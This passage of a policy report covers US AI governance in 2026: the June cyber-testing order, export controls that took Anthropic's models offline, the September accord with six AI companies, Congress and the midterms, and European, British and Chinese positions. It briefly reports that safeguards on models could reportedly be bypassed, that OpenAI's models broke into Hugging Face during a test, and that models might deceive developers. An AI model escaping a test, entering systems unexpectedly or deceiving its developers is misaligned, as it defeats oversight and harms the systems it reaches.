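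All these officials were worried about people using AI to break into computers. Sacks distinguished this worry from existential risk. He said on a podcast that others were treating Mythos "like some existential threat", but he didn't think it was one, provided people used such tools to strengthen their defences. Politicians in both parties were interested in early testing for security reasons. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to advanced models. Tech Policy Press pointed out that a model hasn't passed a safety review just because the National Security Agency (NSA) has studied it in secret.

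### The order of 2 June

Trump planned to sign an order on testing on 21 May, with AI executives present, but cancelled at the last minute. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had lobbied against it overnight, and that Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want to put a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

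He signed a nearly identical order twelve days later. The May draft let companies give the government access to a model up to 90 days before other partners, and the June order cut this to 30. Both versions made the arrangement voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing. The executives' lobbying briefly delayed the order and shortened the testing period, but didn't stop the order. They may have had more influence before the May draft was written.

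The text, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, is almost entirely about cybersecurity. It has three main parts:

- Agencies must strengthen their own defences, and the Treasury must set up a centre to coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair.
- Officials must design secret tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
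- Developers of covered models may give the government early access and work with it to choose which trusted partners get them next.

Biden's order had also covered models that could help build weapons of mass destruction or evade human control, but Trump's covers only hacking. It wouldn't cover a model that was excellent at deceiving its developers but poor at hacking.

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concludes that worry about Mythos had barely changed the administration's overall approach, since the leading companies had already agreed to government tests. That was a reasonable reading of the order's text, but Lutnick took much stronger action ten days after Trump signed it.

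### Two models withdrawn

On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos with more safeguards, meant for general use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the rule covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Anthropic couldn't identify all its foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

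Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and reach the models' full hacking abilities. Axios reports that Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Bessent. Lutnick relied partly on a power to stop exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Using it this way was new, because the Commerce Department had said for years that letting a foreigner use software over the internet wasn't an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

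The government let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. In return, Anthropic promised to let officials test its frontier models before release and to work on a shared scale for rating how serious safeguard failures are, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

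Security may not have been the only motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the controls and that the law didn't require them to. Either a grudge or an emergency could explain a quick decision without such a review.

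The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests that officials were not acting only on a grudge. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and Sam Altman called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad release on 8 July. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon, so officials apparently wanted control over powerful models from any company.

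Critics on both the left and the right concluded that the United States now had a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a request is hardly voluntary when the government has just forced a competitor's product offline. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same argument. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by late June even some technology companies missed Biden's rules. This was presumably because companies could read those rules in advance. Officials finished their voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it still wasn't clear which models the framework covered.

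### Trump and the September accord

Trump's stated beliefs did not change with the policy. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September, Trump called the safety risks of AI a "hoax" and rejected a slowdown. Parekh (2026), summarising New York Times reporting in *AI*, adds that Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Huang was on stage, to say that Dario Amodei's call to pace AI was also a "hoax". At the United Nations General Assembly, Trump said the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control the technology.

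A week later, on 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

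The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. They agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits from 2026.

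The president calls the risk a hoax, but he may have had other reasons to want the accord. It came five weeks before an election, when most voters wanted more regulation, and it let companies show they were acting without a new law. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg said at the signing that the public needed to be confident that the technology worked as intended. The article also reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

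### Hacking or loss of control

A person who fears AI-assisted hacking wants to keep powerful models away from criminals and hostile states. A person who fears loss of control also worries about what a model does in the hands of the company that built it. Almost everything the administration did before September addressed only hacking:

| Action in 2026 | Danger it addressed | Covers loss of control? |
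|---|---|---|
| April meeting with banks | Attackers using models like Mythos | No |
| Executive order, 2 June | Models with advanced hacking abilities | No |
| Export controls, 12 June | Foreign users getting round safeguards | No |
| Accord, as set out on 3 December | Unsafe models, including ones that enter computer systems unexpectedly | Partly |

The December wording is the best evidence of a wider concern. The White House said that the internal controls would "monitor the alignment of models" in critical areas, to make sure models don't access digital systems "in unexpected ways" (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report). That fairly describes what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July. A company could meet the earlier policies by keeping its models secret, but that wouldn't stop a model from breaking out of a test.

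The break-in therefore probably influenced what the accord covers, though the companies may have supplied the wording. The break-in doesn't seem to have prompted the voluntary framework of early August, since the June order had already set a 60-day deadline for it.

### Congress and the midterms

Congress moved more slowly than the White House. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill to require safety tests, but it hadn't advanced five months later. Obernolte had said in 2024 that more lawmakers were questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous. His work on the bill suggests that his priorities had changed, though perhaps not his view of extinction risk.

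On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. Coxon had resigned less than two days before, and senators rarely negotiate a bipartisan bill that quickly, so the resignation may have helped the bill but probably didn't start it. The chairman of the House committee responsible for much AI legislation then said a vote probably wouldn't come until 2027. Congress doesn't appear to have passed a law on frontier AI by early December.

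Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden some state laws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

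Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, AI was a newly prominent campaign issue, but candidates mainly discussed jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

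Transformer also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour safety rules did well. This is weak evidence that AI changed how people voted, because a group that backs likely winners will have a good record even if its advertising persuades nobody. A national swing to the Democrats would also have helped whichever groups supported more Democrats. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar races with and without the spending, or survey voters before and after they saw the advertisements.

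Local ballots are better evidence that people will vote on AI when they see it nearby. CNBC counted 41 measures on data centres in ten states, and Political Wire reported that voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The campaigns were about water, pollution and electricity bills, so the results are weak evidence about fear of extinction, but they give politicians a reason to look tough on AI companies.

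The new Congress meets in January 2027. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but Trump would have to sign it unless two thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union kept the law it agreed in 2023 but delayed some of its main rules for high-risk uses. Parekh reports that the Commission has about 40 people in its AI safety unit and appointed its scientific panel on frontier models only in June 2026. The law largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, so it is unclear whether the law covered the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. On 4 September, four days before Coxon resigned, Ursula von der Leyen gathered senior officials to discuss AI. They considered tougher rules but feared the economic cost if no other country followed.

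British officials spoke about loss of control more directly than American officials did, most clearly in the AI Security Institute's November letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. They were returning to a concern that Rishi Sunak had voiced in 2023, when the Conservatives were in power.

Chinese officials described other dangers. In September the country's top intelligence official warned that AI could pose a risk to the Communist Party, according to Kahn. When the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October, it said one aim was to prevent misuse, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A government can have both worries without expecting AI to escape human control, but they could still give it a reason to negotiate. American and Chinese officials had considered formal talks on AI risks before Trump met Xi Jinping in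 May. Trump's speech to the United Nations four months later left little room for the international agreement on human control that Burnham wants.
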